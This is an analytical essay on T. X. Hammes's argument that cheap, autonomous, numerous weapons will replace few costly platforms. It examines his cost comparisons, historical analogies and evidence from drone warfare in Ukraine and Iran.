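# T. X. Hammes on small, smart and cheap weapons replacing few, exquisite platforms

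## Who Hammes is and what he claims

T. X. Hammes, a retired US Marine Corps colonel and military analyst, has argued since 2014 that it is becoming dangerous for the United States to rely on small numbers of very capable and very expensive aircraft, warships and armored vehicles, as it has since the later Cold War. He expects states and armed groups far weaker than the United States to own cheap, accurate weapons that find their own way to a target, in numbers large enough to overwhelm these expensive machines. He describes this as a contest between "small, smart and many" and "few and exquisite". Armies have since used thousands of cheap drones in Iran and millions in Ukraine, so there is now some evidence for testing his argument.

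Hammes graduated from the US Naval Academy in 1975 and served thirty years in the Marine Corps. He commanded an infantry battalion and an intelligence battalion, took part in operations in Somalia and Iraq, and trained insurgents, according to the Australian Army Research Centre's biography, *Thomas X. Hammes*. He holds a doctorate in modern history from Oxford. In June 2009 he joined the Institute for National Strategic Studies, a research body within the National Defense University, where the Defense Department educates senior officers and officials. His best-known earlier book, *The Sling and the Stone*, is about insurgency and how weak fighters defeat strong states by wearing down their political will. His work on drones partly reflects that outlook, since in it the weaker side often succeeds by making intervention no longer worthwhile. His views are his own, not the US government's,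 and often conflict with what the Defense Department plans to buy.

### The three main texts

Hammes (2014) introduced the contrast between small, smart and cheap weapons and few, exquisite platforms in *The Future of Warfare*, an essay for the online magazine War on the Rocks. Hammes discussed "small", "many" and "smart" in turn, observing that small unmanned craft had already crossed the Atlantic by air and under water, that prices were falling far enough for poor buyers to acquire many of them, and that farmers could already buy drones that flew themselves. The essay is mostly about procurement. It questioned whether the United States needed a new long-range bomber, whether it should keep building Ford-class aircraft carriers, and why it should buy more than 2,400 F-35 fighters.

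In January 2016 the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, published a longer paper by Hammes, *Technologies Converge and Power Diffuses*, which widened the subject from procurement to strategy. Its central idea is the diffusion of power, the spread to small states, armed groups and even individuals of military abilities that only major powers used to have. Hammes drew four consequences for the United States: it loses its immunity to attack, defenders gain a tactical advantage, numbers matter again on the battlefield, and the country must once more plan to mobilize its industry for war. He then asked how these would affect power projection, which means sending forces far from home and keeping them supplied. Allies might refuse the use of their ports and airspace if allowing it exposed their own territory to attack. The basic policy question, he thought, was whether the United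 States could still expect to shape events abroad by force.

The third text, *Cheap Technology Will Challenge U.S. Tactical Dominance* (Hammes 2016), appeared a few months later in *Joint Force Quarterly*, a journal that the National Defense University publishes for officers. It reuses much of the Cato paper, including most of its survey of new technologies, but it has less on grand strategy and more on fighting, and it treats irregular and conventional war separately. On irregular war, Hammes made a point he had raised briefly in 2014, that autonomous weapons will at first favor the less advanced side. An insurgent group that owns no aircraft or armored vehicles has little need to tell its own from the enemy's, whereas Western forces hold themselves to stricter standards of discrimination and will field such weapons later.

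In the article, Hammes also addressed small and medium states, which he said face hazards or opportunities depending on the path they choose. He recommended that they buy cheap weapons in large numbers. Such a state could then have many of the abilities of the most expensive forces at a fraction of the cost, and perhaps keep a much larger power out of its region. It would not have to win a war outright if it could make the larger power's losses exceed any likely gain.

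### The terms, and some neighboring ideas

A platform is the vehicle that carries weapons or sensors, such as a ship, an aircraft or a tank. "Few and exquisite" describes highly capable platforms that cost so much that even a rich country buys only a small number. The US Air Force, for example, first planned to buy 750 F-22 fighters but stopped at 187.

"Small, smart and many" is looser, and Hammes varies it. From 2016 he usually writes "small, smart, and cheap", because low prices make large numbers possible. "Smart" covers both precise guidance and autonomy, the ability of a weapon to navigate, or to find and attack a target, without a human operator's continuous control. "Cheap" is relative. It includes hobbyists' drones, but also the Tomahawk cruise missile, at around a million dollars each, which was the alternative to a new bomber that Hammes worked through in most detail in 2014. "Small"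 has become looser too, since he now also wants merchant ships loaded with missiles in ordinary shipping containers. The owner of any of these can afford to lose them or use them up. This probably explains a shift in his vocabulary. In 2014 he wrote of cheap platforms. Ten years later, in an interview with the *Defense Journal*, Outzen's *Small, smart, many and cheaper* (2024), he mainly advised the United States and its friends to stop concentrating on platforms and concentrate on weapons.

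An earlier version of the phrase appears in *The Small and the Many*, where Martin Libicki (1994) predicted that "the large, the complex, and the few" would have to yield on the battlefield. He argued that cheap silicon would let an army scatter millions of small sensors and transmitters over a battlefield and connect them. The army could then find anything large enough to hold a human being, and guided weapons could already destroy whatever it found. His account includes small armed devices but relies mainly on the sensor network. He also thought that the United States would probably enjoy a decade or two in which its opponents had greatly inferior capabilities. In his first essay, published twenty years later, Hammes worries that the opponents have caught up by buying on the civilian market. The cheap object in his account is usually the weapon itself rather than a sensor.

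Hammes's argument also differs from swarming, a term he borrowed in 2014 and credited to John Arquilla and David Ronfeldt, who had developed the idea in work for the RAND Corporation. In their version, many small, dispersed units coordinate with one another and converge on a target from several directions. Hammes's argument doesn't require coordination, because if each drone can reach a target by itself, a large number of them can strain a defense without communicating. In the Cato paper, he noted that the US Air Force was working on "smart swarms" whose members communicate, and compared these with the "simple, autonomous drones" that a small company or an individual might soon own in quantity. Coordination is hard to engineer, so a version of the thesis that depended on it would have come true later, if at all. In 2025, however, Hammes wrote that swarms of drones and missiles acting together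 would appear soon.

The most widely used term is now "precise mass", which the political scientist Michael Horowitz, a Pentagon official from 2022 to 2024, has done most to spread. Horowitz and Kahn (2026), in *First Ukraine, Now Iran*, define it as the high-volume use of low-cost, increasingly autonomous systems with accurate guidance. That is close to what Hammes had been describing for a decade, and he has adopted the phrase himself. Horowitz and his co-authors differ from him on how far these systems will replace existing forces. Horowitz and Schwartz (2024), in *Stealth and Scale*, hold that precise mass will complement existing forces rather than fully replace them, because an enemy who cannot locate a submarine or a stealthy aircraft cannot overwhelm it, however many accurate weapons he has. They want the Pentagon to invest in both. Horowitz and Kahn see somewhat more room for substitution,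 observing that drones in Ukraine have both complemented and substituted for artillery, cruise missiles and surveillance aircraft.

### The argument step by step

Hammes never sets out his case as a formal argument, but across the three texts it has five parts.

1. Mature technology yields small gains for large sums. Hammes compares today's leading platforms with the battleships of the 1930s, on which navies spent heavily for modest improvements.
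2. Cheap commercial technologies improve fast, and they combine. He calls this convergence: robotics, artificial intelligence, new materials and 3D printing advance together, and the combination does what none of them could do alone.
3. Anyone can buy the results. Much of the technology is on civilian sale, and using it takes far less skill and organization than running an air force or a submarine fleet.
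4. Large numbers of such weapons can overwhelm a few superior systems. Many will fail, but in the 2014 essay Hammes reckoned that a swarm might succeed with only half its members working. Nor must they beat a fighter in the air if they can reach it on the ground.
5. The United States should therefore change what it buys.

The first three premises concern technology and markets. A critic could accept all three and still reject the fourth by arguing that defenders will learn to stop cheap weapons at low cost. Hammes allowed for this possibility in 2016. He noted that the Pentagon was testing jammers and directed-energy weapons (lasers and microwaves) against drones, and asked it to run those tests against an opponent who thinks and adapts.

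Hammes has grown more confident in the fourth premise since the Cato paper, where he wrote that many small weapons "may simply overwhelm" a few complex ones. He repeated those words in *Key Technologies and the Revolution of Small, Smart, and Cheap* (Hammes 2020), a chapter in a National Defense University volume, but wrote in the next sentence that such weapons "will defeat" the current American inventory. In his 2024 interview with Outzen, he used only "will". He therefore adopted the stronger wording before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, although he now draws most of his evidence from that war.

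There is also a gap between the fourth premise and the fifth. Even if cheap weapons can disable an aircraft carrier, they may not be able to do its job of projecting force across an ocean. Hammes saw this difficulty. He wrote that if experiments showed that defenders had the advantage, the Defense Department would have to work out how US forces could still carry out inherently offensive missions, but the Cato paper doesn't explain how they could.

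### How strong a conclusion

"Change what it buys" can mean at least three things: the United States could add cheap systems to its existing forces, buy fewer costly platforms, or eventually replace those platforms altogether. Hammes has supported each of these, sometimes in the same text.

In 2014 Hammes proposed to "limit our buys" of advanced fighters and bombers and "augment them" with small, smart and many systems. He suggested considering a ceiling of six or seven hundred F-35s. Together with about 180 F-22s, these would handle the missions against the strongest air defenses, while older fighters and large numbers of inexpensive drones did the rest. He defended the proposal on the modest ground that nobody can predict the future of war, so a country should hedge. That defense is easy to accept, because a hedge makes sense even if the fourth premise has only a fair chance of being true.

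In his 2016 Cato paper, Hammes asked whether the Pentagon should move from a few exquisite platforms to large numbers of cheaper, individually less capable ones. In *Joint Force Quarterly* the same year, he wrote of the exquisite platforms that it made more sense to explore "augmenting them and, in time, replacing them". The word "explore" makes this tentative, and he set no date. But replacement differs from a hedge, because a country that gives up its crewed aircraft is betting that the fourth premise is right, and will need decades to rebuild them if it is wrong.

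In his 2020 chapter, Hammes linked the mild conclusion to the strong one by arguing that new military technology first assists the old, then becomes its partner and finally replaces it. He judged that drones and missiles were already making crewed aircraft obsolete, and urged airmen to speed up the replacement. He was more cautious about land warfare, where he thought replacement would need extensive wargames and field trials because machines cope badly with conflicts in which soldiers must judge what people intend.

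His fullest recent statement is *We Can't Buy Our Way Out* (Hammes 2025), a paper for the Stimson Center, another Washington think tank. In it he says he does not propose to eliminate exquisite platforms at once. He would stop building Ford-class carriers at four, which by his count still leaves the Navy ten carriers through 2038 and four through 2072. He endorses moving as much as 15 percent of the defense budget from older systems to new technology, a shift on the scale that a commission under General David Berger, a former head of the Marine Corps, had recommended. He goes further on aviation. He argues that the services must keep flying their current aircraft but begin phasing them out as drones and missiles take over deep strike and even the close support of troops.

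Hammes gives his harshest diagnosis in the slides for a 2026 National Defense University lecture, *The Changing Character of Warfare*, where he labels existing systems outranged, fragile, unaffordable and unreplaceable. His prescription is fairly restrained. Under "Initial analysis" he still recommends a "high-low mix", the usual term for a force that combines a few top-end systems with many simpler ones. For current platforms, his advice is to "reduce/slow/stop buys" and to spend on keeping the existing ones ready for use. He does not say which of those three options applies to which platforms.

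This looks like the mix that Horowitz and Schwartz favor, but they would keep investing in submarines and stealthy aircraft as a lasting part of the force. Hammes's high end looks more like the fleet the United States already owns, maintained as it ages.

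## The argument from cost

Hammes advises letting the costly fleet age because, in his view, mature technology yields small gains for large sums. He argues that the same money spent on a young technology may buy a country a capability it has never had. His main evidence comes from interwar navies.

### Battleships and aircraft

Hammes told this story in *Beyond carriers*, a 2013 article for the Armed Forces Journal, and has repeated it several times since. At the start of the First World War navies considered the battleship the decisive weapon, and the war's one great fleet battle, at Jutland, seemed to prove them right. So they kept improving it. Between the American New York class, built before the war, and the Iowa class of the Second World War, displacement grew from 27,000 to 48,500 tons, the main guns from 14 to 16 inches and top speed from 21 to 33 knots. Japan's Yamato class reached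 71,660 tons. Yet the newest ships did the same job as the oldest, which was to come within gun range of an enemy ship and shell it.

Aircraft in 1914 were slow and barely armed, and one early attempt at air combat involved a grappling hook. The US Navy still favored battleships between the wars. By Hammes's count, it built 18 of them and only eight carriers, three of which were conversions of other ships. But civilian manufacturers were competing to build better aircraft, much as drone makers do today, and the Navy benefited from their work. By 1941 carrier aircraft dominated naval warfare in the Pacific, and the fast battleships the Navy had spent heavily on in the late 1930s served mostly as anti-aircraft escorts.

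In the *Joint Force Quarterly* article, Hammes conceded that this transition took nearly 20 years and that the early spending on battleships was therefore correct. He thought the navies' mistake was missing the moment when aircraft overtook the battle line. This concession makes the case much less useful as a guide to procurement. The case supports experimenting with new weapons in any year, but a buyer also needs to know when to stop ordering the old ones, and Hammes offers no test for that. In 2013 he thought the moment had not arrived, writing that the United States would still need the carrier and its aircraft until the new autonomous weapons existed.

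The carrier also fits poorly into an argument for cheap weapons, because it was one large, costly platform replacing another. According to an article in Military Strategy Magazine, the US Navy ended its battleship program after the Battle of Midway in June 1942, and the carrier became the new capital ship. In the Cato paper, Hammes avoids this problem by treating the aircraft, rather than the ships, as the "small, smart, and many" weapons of that war. That is reasonable if the question is what sank the battleships. But the aircraft needed carriers to bring them within range, and those that survived flew back to be used again. The episode is good evidence that a new kind of weapon can displace an established one, but only weak evidence that cheap platforms can replace expensive ones. Submarines, which Hammes mentions only in passing, may be the better precedent, since navies invested little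 in them, yet they wrecked Japan's industry and nearly defeated Britain.

An older case weighs against Hammes's argument. In the late nineteenth century, France hoped that swarms of cheap torpedo boats would make the British battleship obsolete. According to an essay for the Hoover Institution, Britain responded with a bigger and more complex vessel, the torpedo boat destroyer, which outclassed the torpedo boats and worked alongside the battleships. The essay adds that large platforms can take on new weapons and sensors more easily than small ones. Three American admirals argued similarly for the aircraft carrier in 2013, noting that the USS Midway had stayed useful for almost five decades by replacing its propeller aircraft with jets. Hammes replied in the Armed Forces Journal that if a ship's payload matters more than the ship, as the head of the Navy was then saying, many other vessels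 could deliver that payload too.

### One bomber or 4,000 missiles

In his 2014 essay, Hammes compared the cost of the long-range bomber the Air Force was planning, now the B-21 Raider, with that of Tomahawk cruise missiles. He calculated that the price of one bomber would buy 4,000 missiles, and thought 6,000 more realistic given how far bombers usually run over budget.

The answer depends on the two prices, and Hammes used a high one for the bomber and a low one for the missile. The Air Force's chief of staff had projected $550 million per bomber. Hammes preferred the $2 billion suggested by Tom Christie, a former head of weapons testing at the Pentagon, because the previous stealth bomber, the B-2, had cost $2.1 billion against an early estimate of $456 million. He reported a current price of $1.1 million for the Tomahawk but used $470,000. He got that figure by cutting the inflation-adjusted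 price of an older model, $785,000, by 40 percent, the saving that Lockheed Martin expected from 3D printing satellites.

| Price of one bomber | Price of one Tomahawk | Missiles per bomber |
|---|---|---|
| $2 billion (Christie) | $470,000 (hoped for) | about 4,255 |
| $2 billion | $1.1 million (reported) | about 1,800 |
| $550 million (Air Force) | $470,000 | about 1,170 |
| $550 million | $1.1 million | 500 |

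The bomber's estimated price has since stayed much closer to the Air Force's figure than to Christie's. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Strategic Bombers* (2026), the Air Force still projects $550 million per aircraft in 2010 dollars if it buys 100. Cook (2026), in *New US B-21 Raider stealth bomber passes major weapons milestone*, puts the inflation-adjusted price at just under $700 million in late 2022. That figure excludes development, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Bomber Details* explained before the Air Force awarded the contract. But even $20 billion of development would add only $200 million per aircraft if spread over 100 aircraft.

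If the Tomahawk's price had also kept pace with inflation, one bomber would still buy about 500 of them. In his 2026 slides for the National Defense University, Hammes prices two other American long-range cruise missiles, the LRASM and the JASSM-ER, at $3.3 million each, so a B-21 would buy only about 210. The cheap missiles have come from new designs. Hammes also lists the Barracuda-500, made by the American company Anduril, at $220,000, and a Ukrainian missile with a range of 3,000 kilometers at $500,000. One B-21 would buy about 1,400 of the Ukrainian missiles or 3,100 Barracudas, although the Barracuda flies less than half as far as a Tomahawk. Hammes was therefore too hopeful about the price of established missiles, but roughly right about what a long-range missile could cost.

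### Seven hundred drones for one fighter

In a newer comparison in the slides, Hammes writes that one F-35A fighter costs as much over its lifetime as 700 Valkyries, uncrewed jets that he prices at $3 million each. Those 700 jets cost $2.1 billion, which is his figure for ensuring that one F-35A works. He puts the lifetime cost of a single F-35A at $855 million, enough to buy 285 Valkyries. The larger figure is about two and a half times that, as if he expected only two aircraft in five to be fit to fly at any moment. He gives no such figure for the Valkyrie, which will also break down sometimes. The Valkyrie's price is also uncertain. One page of an earlier version of the slides, for the National Defense University, lists it at $2 million to $5 million, and at $5 million each, $855 million buys 171.

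It also may not be fair to compare the Valkyrie's purchase price with a lifetime cost for the F-35. The $855 million looks like an average of everything the F-35 program will ever cost, since multiplying it by the 2,443 aircraft that the United States planned to buy gives about $2.1 trillion. The purchase price under the latest contracts is about $104 million per aircraft with its engine, averaged over the three versions, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-35 Price Rising due to New Upgrades, Inflation, More*. That would buy 35 Valkyries.

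Hammes's method is nearly fair for a missile, because the purchase price is most of what a missile will cost. It can sit in its container for years, and nobody has to fly it every week to stay in practice. A crewed aircraft needs fuel, pilots and mechanics for decades. Hammes noted in 2014 that the B-2 cost $164,000 per flight hour. Unlike a missile, the Valkyrie can land and fly again. A force of 700 would need storage, spare parts and launch crews, and the Air Force would probably have to replace all of them at least once during the working life of an F-35.

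If a Valkyrie had no running costs, one F-35 would cost roughly as much as 285 of them. If its running costs were as high relative to its price as the F-35's, the number would be about 35 again. The true number probably lies between the two, since drones need no pilots and fewer training flights. That is still many drones per fighter, but far fewer than 700.

### What equal cost leaves out

None of these sums compares what the two purchases can do. The clearest example is Hammes's comparison, made in 2014 and again in 2016, of one Virginia-class submarine with 17,500 underwater gliders at the same total cost. The glider he meant is a slow research vehicle five feet long. He thought a navy could turn it into a weapon, but even then it could do only a few of the things a submarine does. His comparisons are sounder when both weapons are expendable, as in his estimate that 15 Barracudas cost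 as much as one LRASM.

The most important omission in an equal-cost comparison is reuse. A bomber that carries 20 bombs can drop 500 in 25 flights, and a bomb costs far less than a cruise missile. In a 2012 RAND report for the Air Force, *Expendable Missiles vs. Reusable Platform Costs and Historical Data*, Thomas Hamilton estimated what this is worth by comparing a new stealth bomber with a converted airliner that launches cruise missiles from a safe distance. His bomber costs $20 billion to develop and $600 million to buy, flies 1.3 times a day and drops 20 bombs at $50,000 each. His airliner costs $5 billion to develop and $100 million to buy, and carries 50 missiles at $2 million each, with two missiles for every target.

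On these assumptions the bomber saves $3.95 million in weapons on every strike. Those savings have to pay back an extra $15 billion of development, which takes about 3,800 strikes. They also have to pay back the higher price of the aircraft, and that takes about five days however intense the war, because more strikes per day require more aircraft. If *I* is the number of strikes per day, the two methods cost the same in a war that lasts *D* days:

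*D* = 3,797 / *I* + 4.8

Hamilton printed 5.75 instead of 4.8, apparently because he forgot to subtract the cost of the airliners, but the slip doesn't affect his argument. American and allied aircraft delivered about 1,343 weapons a day during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which puts the break-even point just under eight days into the 22-day campaign. Missiles were cheaper only for brief operations such as the four-day bombing of Iraq in 1998. Hamilton concluded that relying on missiles alone becomes too expensive in any war longer than about ten days.

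He also found that his conclusion would survive any change in prices smaller than about tenfold. The Barracuda-500 comes close to that limit, at about a ninth of the price Hamilton assumed for a missile in 2012. The break-even point for the 2003 campaign moves from eight days to 34 if missiles cost the $470,000 Hammes hoped for, and to 78 if they cost $220,000, as the Barracuda does. At that price, missiles would have been cheaper than the bomber for that campaign, provided that two were still enough for each target. If smaller warheads and enemy defenses raised the number of Barracudas per target to eight, the bomber would again be cheaper.

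Hamilton charged the bomber's whole cost to a single war, which is unfair because a bomber may serve for 30 years or more and fight in several. A country that has used up its missiles must also buy more before it can fight again, and Hammes himself notes in his slides that the war with Iran consumed years of munitions production. But Hamilton also favored the bomber by leaving out its operating cost and not considering how many would be shot down. The omission of losses matters most for Hammes's thesis, because a reusable aircraft saves money only if it survives to fly again.

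Hamilton (2021), in *Comparing the Cost-Effectiveness of Expendable Versus Reusable Small Air Vehicles*, did take losses into account. He found that reusable drones were much cheaper if a war required more than a few flights, with exceptions that included a long period of heavy losses. Larger American drones have recently been through such a period. Miller (2026), in *Are Expensive Drones Numbered?*, reports that the United States lost at least 45 Reapers in its operations against Iran in 2026. The year before, it lost seven over Yemen in six weeks, together worth more than $200 million. Miller takes these losses as a reason to buy cheaper drones that a force can afford to replace.

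The Reaper is slow and was not designed for stealth, so its losses are a poor guide to how a B-21 would fare. Long-range attack drones are cheap, but according to a chapter published by the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), they fly slowly and carry small warheads, so defenders stop most of them and they cannot destroy many hardened targets. The chapter's author expects them to keep supplementing missiles, partly by distracting air defenses, but not to replace them. Some targets require a very large bomb. When the United States struck Iran's nuclear facilities in June 2025, it relied on seven B-2s, which can carry a bomb designed for deeply buried targets.

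Hammes answers that a country needs to carry out certain missions and should not care which platform does it. "The critical military functions will remain," he wrote in 2014, and only the way of performing them would change. In *An End to Exquisite Weapons*, he argues that weapons able to launch from air, sea or land would let the United States avoid much of the expense of its present systems. One example is merchant ships carrying missiles in containers. He estimates that a large one would cost $125 million with its missiles and drones, so the price of one Constellation-class frigate would buy eight, carrying a total of between 320 and 2,000 missiles. This is a better comparison than the one with the Valkyries because it includes both the vehicle and the weapons.

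The reply works well when the mission is to hit a target at a known position. It works less well for a frigate's other duties, such as hunting submarines, or for a stealth aircraft that finds targets as well as attacking them. The missiles also still need something to carry them across an ocean. Hammes is in effect arguing for cheaper platforms, and how cheap they can be depends on how much danger they face.

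### What he advised and what the Pentagon bought

Besides suggesting a ceiling of 600 or 700 F-35s, Hammes drew on early aviation in 2014 to advise on developing cheap weapons. Nobody could predict then which designs would succeed, so manufacturers repeatedly tested and improved their aircraft before the services adopted them. Each attempt cost so little that they could abandon failures. The F-35 was hard to abandon because it was manufactured in 45 states and had powerful supporters in Congress. Hammes warned that the Pentagon must choose a different path before a new system gains that kind of support. This is perhaps his most persuasive advice on procurement, because it doesn't depend on his cost comparisons between bombers and missiles.

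By late 2026 the Pentagon had acted on part of Hammes's argument. American engineers took three months to copy Iran's Shahed attack drone, according to his slides for the National Defense University. The copy, called LUCAS, costs $35,000, and a task force in the Middle East has it. The Pentagon is also setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to unite its drone programs and aims to have it operating by October 1, 2027, according to an internal memo of November 30 that DefenseScoop reported on in December 2026. But some of the new drones are expensive. Hammes lists two models meant to fly alongside crewed fighters at $25 million to $30 million each, eight to ten times his price for a Valkyrie. He had predicted in 2014 that the Pentagon would struggle to keep costs down.

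It has not followed the other half of his advice, to buy fewer of the costly platforms. In September 2025 it agreed with Lockheed Martin on another 296 F-35s for $24.3 billion, before engines. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the estimated cost of acquiring the whole American fleet has risen by $51 billion since 2023, to $536 billion. The Air Force requested $6.1 billion for the B-21 for fiscal year 2027 alone, according to the Congressional Research Service. That sum would buy about 174,000 LUCAS drones. The Air Force plans to buy at least 100 of the bombers, and some experts want a fleet of 200 stealth bombers. The manufacturer is raising its production capacity by 25 percent, and the first aircraft should reach their base in 2027. The Air Force and the Navy are each getting a new fighter, both still in development. Cook expects much cheaper drones to accompany this generation of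 aircraft and take on the most dangerous tasks, so that the crewed jets can stay farther from harm.

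## How precision strike spreads to small states and armed groups

The United States has little say over who else buys cheap weapons. Hammes thought converging civilian technologies would let small states and armed groups hit distant targets accurately, with each removing a different obstacle.

### What each technology adds

3D printing, also called additive manufacturing, would make it possible to produce these weapons in large numbers. A printer builds an object in layers from a digital file, so a factory can change products by loading new software. In *Joint Force Quarterly*, Hammes cited a plant at the delivery company UPS that ran 100 printers with one worker per shift and planned to expand to 1,000 printers.

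New companies were launching small satellites that could photograph the same place several times a day, and they planned to sell the images along with an interpretation of them. A group with no satellites of its own could then follow activity at a port or an airfield. Hammes (2017), in *Expeditionary Operations in the Fourth Industrial Revolution*, warned that American naval forces would soon be unable to "disappear" at sea.

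Efficient small aircraft and sea gliders would provide long range. In his 2014 essay, Hammes described a drone that flew from Newfoundland to Scotland in 1998 on two gallons of fuel. Five years later, a hobbyist built 23 model aircraft for a crossing to Ireland and succeeded on the third launch. Hammes wrote that such craft "lack only a payload" to become precision weapons. But a payload leaves less weight for fuel, and a sea glider needs months to cross an ocean, so these journeys are weaker evidence for long-range weapons than he suggests. He also claims that new explosives will make small weapons more destructive, but admits that secrecy makes the research hard to assess.

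AI would provide navigation and target recognition. Satellite navigation can bring a drone to a set of coordinates, but the signal is weak among tall buildings and an enemy can jam it. Drones that navigate with cameras and motion sensors don't need the signal. Recognition software lets a drone pick out a particular kind of object, such as a truck. Hammes thought in 2016 that small commercial drones already carried enough AI for many military uses.

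### Why he puts AI at the center

Hammes called AI the development that makes the convergence "such a dangerous threat". Most small drones take instructions from a pilot by radio, so a defender can stop them by jamming the signal. An autonomous drone needs no instructions after launch, so it has no radio link to jam. Autonomy also lets more drones attack together, because flying 1,000 piloted drones at once takes about 1,000 pilots. As evidence that such weapons were close, Hammes cited a 2015 open letter in which more than 1,000 researchers called for a ban on them and described them as feasible "within years, not decades".

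Hammes expected remotely controlled drones to come first, and they did. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, studied the first 18 months of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in *Evolution Not Revolution* (2024). It found that humans still piloted most drones on both sides. Both armies said they were using AI to improve accuracy, but the center judged that this use was probably limited. Jamming was the most effective defense, and small attack drones steered through a video feed needed very skilled pilots.

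Autonomy has spread since then, mostly in partial forms. Paul Scharre, an analyst at the same think tank, wrote in *Losing the War of the Future* (Foreign Affairs, 2026) that most drones still have a remote pilot or use simple automation, such as following a planned route. Many Ukrainian drones can now fly the last few hundred meters alone if jamming cuts the link, and some long-range ones navigate without satellite signals. In *Ukraine's Drone War*, a 2026 report for the Hudson Institute, Kasapoğlu likewise found that fully autonomous combat had not arrived. In most cases a person still flies or supervises the drone while AI identifies objects or helps with the final approach. He treats Russia's V2U, which appears to choose targets itself, as an exception.

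Hammes's 2026 slides for the National Defense University are more bullish, but compatible with this. Under the heading "Autonomous Attack Drones", they list more than 100,000 deliveries in 2025, about one in forty of the four million drones that Scharre says Ukraine makes each year. They also list a Ukrainian drone that is autonomous against fixed targets but needs remote control against moving ones.

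Ukraine has also found a way around jamming that Hammes did not foresee in 2016. Some of its drones trail a thin optical cable, which carries the pilot's commands without a radio signal. By September 2026, these made up 70 percent of the drones that Ukraine's National Guard was using, up from about a fifth, according to Vivdych's *20% to 70%* (2026). Each drone in the air still needs a pilot, so the cable does not solve the pilot shortage.

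Ukraine can use millions of drones with far fewer pilots because a pilot whose drone crashes into its target can launch another. Its Unmanned Systems Forces have about 20,000 soldiers, by Kasapoğlu's estimate, and every maneuver brigade has its own drone company or battalion. So an army with enough pilots can wear down an enemy over months without much AI. Sending thousands of drones against moving targets in a single hour would require the autonomy Hammes had in mind. But a drone flying a preset route to a fixed target needs neither a pilot nor advanced AI. Russia launched more than 8,000 long-range drones and decoys at Ukrainian cities in May 2026.

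### Who fields autonomous weapons first

Hammes expected Western forces, with their stricter standards, to field autonomous weapons later than armed groups or a "less ethical state". He developed the point around 2019 in a paper for the Hoover Institution. Western governments were debating whether a drone must keep a link to its operators so they could call off an attack. He thought insurgents would treat the drone as a round of ammunition. A drone without the link would be simpler and harder to jam.

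There is little evidence for this prediction so far. Hammes himself says Israel fielded the Harop, a drone that searches for and attacks targets, in 2005. The United States now has LUCAS, its copy of Iran's Shahed, which his slides describe as autonomous. Russia's V2U fits the prediction better because Russia has shown little concern for civilians. Ukrainians told Hudson researchers that Russian pilots were training on live civilian targets in Kherson. But Russia is a major military power, and none of these examples involves an armed group.

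The Hoover paper also gives a reason to expect armed groups to adopt new technology late. In the 1980s Hammes worked with ten insurgent groups, all of which refused the advanced equipment that the United States encouraged them to use. Their lives depended on their equipment, and they preferred what they knew. Commercial drones were flying by the late 1990s, but he dates the first insurgent use for surveillance to 2014 and for attack to 2016, when hobbyists everywhere had them. If that pattern holds, insurgents will start using autonomy once it is common in shop-bought products, probably years after the leading armies do.

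### Ten thousand drones a day

Hammes's best-known estimate is that a small factory with 100 printers could make 10,000 drones a day. He based it on a University of Virginia team that had printed a drone in a day. At that speed, 100 printers would make only 100 drones a day, but he expected a new printing process to be 100 times faster, which would let each printer finish a drone about every 14 minutes.

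One company had already reached that speed with some products, but Hammes did not show that it could do so with a drone. In 2017 he noted that printing speed depends greatly on the material and the part, and he narrowed the claim to 10,000 drone "bodies". A printed body still needs a motor, a battery and electronics before it can fly, so the factory would also need 10,000 sets of these every day. Hammes recognized that assembly and shipping would become the bottleneck and suggested that robots could do both. In *Joint Force Quarterly* he added that launching thousands of drones together would require careful organization, planning and equipment.

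Ukraine now makes about four million drones a year, or 11,000 a day, which is roughly what Hammes expected from one small factory. (His slides put the number of drones in Ukraine at over 10 million in 2026, which may include Russia's.) Ukraine reached this output in a different way. According to CNAS, volunteer networks bought, modified and built drones for the troops and set up training courses. They could supply drones because most of the parts were commercial. Kasapoğlu attributes the later growth to simple, expendable designs that manufacturers can change quickly after feedback from the front. Private groups still fill gaps that the government leaves.

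This supports Hammes's broader claim that civilian industry can produce weapons in quantities that traditional arms makers cannot match. Money alone is evidently not enough to achieve such quantities. The United States has about 140 times Ukraine's GDP, by Scharre's figures, but its Army is acquiring only 50,000 drones. An earlier Pentagon program, Replicator, aimed for thousands of cheap autonomous systems and produced hundreds.

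Ukraine's success also depends on China. Nearly all uncrewed systems contain materials or components from Chinese factories, according to Kasapoğlu, and China makes 90 percent of the world's supply of the strong magnets that motors need. Substitutes exist but cost much more. Hammes's argument requires that anyone can buy these materials and components. A group that wants a few hundred drones will probably still be able to, since it can buy from the same sellers as hobbyists. But Beijing can much more easily notice and cut off a country that needs millions.

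### How far down the ability spreads

*The Diffusion of Drone Warfare?* (2016), by the political scientists Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli, challenged the idea that military technology spreads easily. Published in the same year as Hammes's Cato paper, it argued that industrial, organizational and infrastructural constraints would hold back that spread. A country that acquires drones still has to build the organization and infrastructure to use them in complex operations. Gilli and Gilli therefore concluded in *Are We Really Entering the Age of Drone Warfare?* that drones were unlikely to redistribute military power between countries. The Diplomat's interview *Why Concerns Over Drone Proliferation Are Overblown* (2016) made the same case and added that even rifle fire and off-the-shelf software could defeat the drones of the time.

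That last point was correct about individual drones but mattered less than it seemed. CNAS found that both armies in Ukraine generally accepted heavy losses and bought more cheap drones, because protecting each one against jamming would have raised its price. The point about organization has proved more important. Ukraine needed trained pilots, software to share what its drones saw, and reliable communications. CNAS also found that Ukraine could not fully match Russia in purpose-built military drones, which depend on technology unavailable on the civilian market. How much these requirements limit the spread of precision strike depends on who is trying to acquire the weapons.

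**Small and medium states** have gained the most. Ukraine built its drone forces within a few years, while under attack, and rented some of the infrastructure it lacked. Kasapoğlu regards satellite links, including the commercial service Starlink, as the decisive factor in Ukraine's campaign against Russia's Black Sea Fleet. Iran became a major drone producer under sanctions and supplied thousands of drones to Russia, so the technology spread from a medium power to a great one. But Ukraine and Iran are populous countries with many engineers, so their experience is weaker evidence of what a really small state could do.

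Armed groups with a state sponsor can get long-range weapons without developing them. Hammes has always partly acknowledged that sponsorship matters. In 2014 he conceded that large deployments of drones like the Harpy, an Israeli design that hunts radars, required "a well-funded state military". In the Hoover paper he left out the most capable drones because most groups could not get them unless a state chose to provide them. In his 2026 slides he still says that convergence favors non-state actors, but he adds a "powerful role for outside sponsors" and lists long-range precision strike and swarms under it.

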